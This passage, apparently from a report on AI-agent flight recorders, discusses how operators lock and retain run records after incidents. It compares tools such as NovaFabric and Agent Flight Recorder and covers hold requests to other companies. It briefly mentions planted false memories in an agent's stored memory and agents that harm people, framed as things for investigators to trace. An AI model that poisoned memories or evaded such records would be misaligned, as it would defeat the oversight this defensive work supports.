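The formula also treats every stored record as complete. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested an open-source recorder for AI agents and found that an early version had silently failed to save any network calls, file changes or human approvals. In a later test, the recorder's server confirmed 41,774 uploads without writing any entries to its database or logging an error. Such faults affect flagged and unflagged runs alike. If they made 5 percent of records unusable, the loss in the 30-day design would rise from 6.1 to 10.8 percent. An operator should therefore regularly open a few stored records to check that the contents are there.

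### Who may set and release the lock

Any trigger or any employee who handles complaints should be able to set the lock, but neither the agent nor the monitor should be able to release it.

The operator needs a way to release locks. Without one, if harmful runs are as rare as in the earlier example, the operator would lock about 1,000 harmless runs a day and keep their private data for two years. Two people who don't work on the agent could approve each release, and the brief log could record their names and reason. The run's record would then return to the ordinary 30-day schedule. Once someone confirms that a run did harm, the operator can move its record to write-once storage, which prevents changes and deletions until a set date.

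*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that records should be more independent of the operator. It attributes a flight recorder's value to the outsiders who build and seal it and control when anyone opens it. An operator's own log is more like a logbook written by the crew. This comparison overstates the flight recorder's independence, since the crew often has to stop it, but an operator whose agent has harmed someone has a reason to let the record expire. After a confirmed incident, deleting the record could therefore require the agreement of an outsider, such as a regulator.

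According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), American broker-dealers must keep electronic records in write-once storage or maintain an audit trail that lets them recreate the original if a record is altered or deleted. The rule doesn't settle whether an AI agent's prompts, reasoning and memory changes count as records.

A lock should also cover only the runs that need it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a later report on the same recorder, describes holds that lock a whole registry, or collection of records. While a hold is active, nobody can delete any run's record from it. If the operator in this example kept everything in one registry, a six-week hold over one suspicious run would add 21 terabytes and nearly double the store. It would also block the recorder's command for erasing personal data. Holds on individual records are planned.

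Staff can think they have saved a record when they haven't. In LangSmith, adding a trace to a dataset copies its inputs and outputs, but the original still expires. Langfuse's *Data Retention* gives the same warning about a competing service. LangChain also lets administrators on its enterprise plan block extended retention without disabling feedback, so an employee could flag a trace without extending its retention. Once a trace expires, LangChain can't restore it. An operator's system should confirm each lock by showing which records it covers and until when.

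### What the lock saves from before the trigger

The lock covers the whole run from its first instruction, along with the agent's standing instructions, permissions and model version at the time. Pustozerova and colleagues would add the agent's effective autonomy, which is how far it could act without approval in that run. That level of autonomy may differ from what its designers intended.

The cause may also lie in an earlier run. Hindsight can save recent requests along with the one that triggered it. According to LangChain, a LangSmith rule that applies to a whole conversation thread extends the retention of every trace in that thread. If the agent has stored memory, the lock also has to cover the runs that wrote the memories the flagged run read, even if those runs belong to other conversations.

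NovaFabric's format has separate links for writing and reading a memory. If someone plants a false memory, investigators could use these links to tell which run stored it and which runs it later influenced. But the recorder's ordinary capture writes neither link, only three other kinds.

If every flagged run brings in three earlier ones, the locked records take up 14.6 terabytes instead of 3.65, and the whole design takes about 33 terabytes. If each earlier run also depends on three others, going back three steps locks 39 earlier runs for each flagged one, which can be excessive. The automatic lock can stop after one step, and a person can extend it.

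The lock can't recover the full record of a run that stored a memory 45 days ago, because the operator deleted that record after 30 days. The operator can avoid this by saving each new memory with the text it came from. If 5 percent of runs store a memory and each copy is 100 kilobytes, two years of copies take less than 0.4 terabytes.

### Extending the lock to other companies

The lock also has to cover the records that the model provider and the tools' operators hold. To make this possible, the deployer, the company that runs the agent, has to include the run's reference number in every call, and each company has to store that number with its own entries.

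When a trigger fires, the deployer's software sends each company a hold request that gives the reference number and the times of the calls, and asks it to keep the records until a given date. Each company replies with a list of what it has saved. The reference numbers serve the same purpose as Hindsight's breadcrumbs, but a company, unlike a machine, can refuse the request.

A request must also reach each company before its retention window closes. Suppose an email service keeps its logs for seven days. If the harmful runs that the triggers miss take an average of 60 days to come to light, only 11 percent of them do so within those seven days. If the triggers catch 90 percent of harmful runs at once, the email service's part is missing for 8.9 percent of all harmful runs, compared with 6.1 percent for the deployer's own record. Zhang and colleagues consider a software trace practically worthless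 once any machine has lost its part. Such a loss does less damage to an agent's record, because the deployer's copy can contain both the request and the response for every call.

False alarms would soon burden the other companies. This operator alone would send each of them up to 1,000 requests a day, nearly all about harmless runs. An automatic flag could instead trigger a request to keep records for an extra 30 days, and only a person who had looked at the run could request two years.

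The companies need to agree on this before anything goes wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a recorder, which the parties can choose to have, that keeps an encrypted copy of what an agent sends to and receives from another organisation. Their agreement determines who holds the copy and when anyone may open it, and a separately stored hash shows whether a copy produced later is genuine. The agreement could also specify how long to keep the copy and who may order a hold.

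Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a recorder for disputes between companies that don't trust each other's logs. When one company's agent delegates a task to another's, the second agent's log entry includes the hash of the original request in the first company's log. The recorder also publishes a hash of each batch of entries on a public blockchain, so neither company can rewrite its log unnoticed. Publishing the hashes costs $2.30 per 100,000 events at the fees they assume. But if a company loses the stored text, the hash proves only that a record existed.

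### NovaFabric and Agent Flight Recorder

Neither recorder decides which runs are worth keeping.

| | NovaFabric, October 2026 | Agent Flight Recorder, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Prompts, responses, tool calls, network and file activity, approvals | Eight fields per action, without the model's reasoning |
| Incident trigger | None | None described |
| Expiry and locks | Scheduled deletion, write-once storage, registry-wide holds | No expiry or lock described; new entries only add to the log |
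| Measured storage | 76 KB per short run | 512 bytes per event |
| Measured delay | 4.56 seconds per run, plus about half a millisecond per call | 48 microseconds per event (median) |

Agent Flight Recorder's eight fields cover the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent used, the software versions and any delegation. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns and may be off limits for customers to log under the provider's rules. These fields suit a brief log. If each run has 40 events, two years of entries take up 1.5 terabytes, less than half the space the design allows for them. A full record should also include the reasoning.

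NovaFabric is closer to a full record because it stores complete prompts and responses. Its 76-kilobyte average is weak evidence about long tasks, since the test runs averaged 1.3 model calls and 4.3 tool calls. The 4.56-second delay is fixed, so it adds about 1.5 percent to a five-minute run but nearly doubles a five-second one.

In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September tests, NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and every call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. But its records contained, on average, 65 percent of the types of evidence each scenario called for, mainly because the recorder could not yet capture some types, such as commands that start other programs. Only two of ten replays finished, because the software replayed the model's responses but tried to contact the real tools. The October version also replays some recorded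 tool results, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not repeated the tests.

NovaFabric's developers have ruled out real-time monitoring, so an operator would have to supply the triggers and connect them to the holds. Vispute and Kadam's recorder handles expiry and locking more simply. By default, it deletes records after 14 days or once there are more than 50, and a user can pin those worth keeping. They estimate that a ten-step run takes up 25 to 130 kilobytes, compared with about 560 for a full snapshot at every step. The limit of 50 may suit a developer working on one computer, but at 100,000 runs a day, a user would have about 43 seconds to pin a record before it was deleted.
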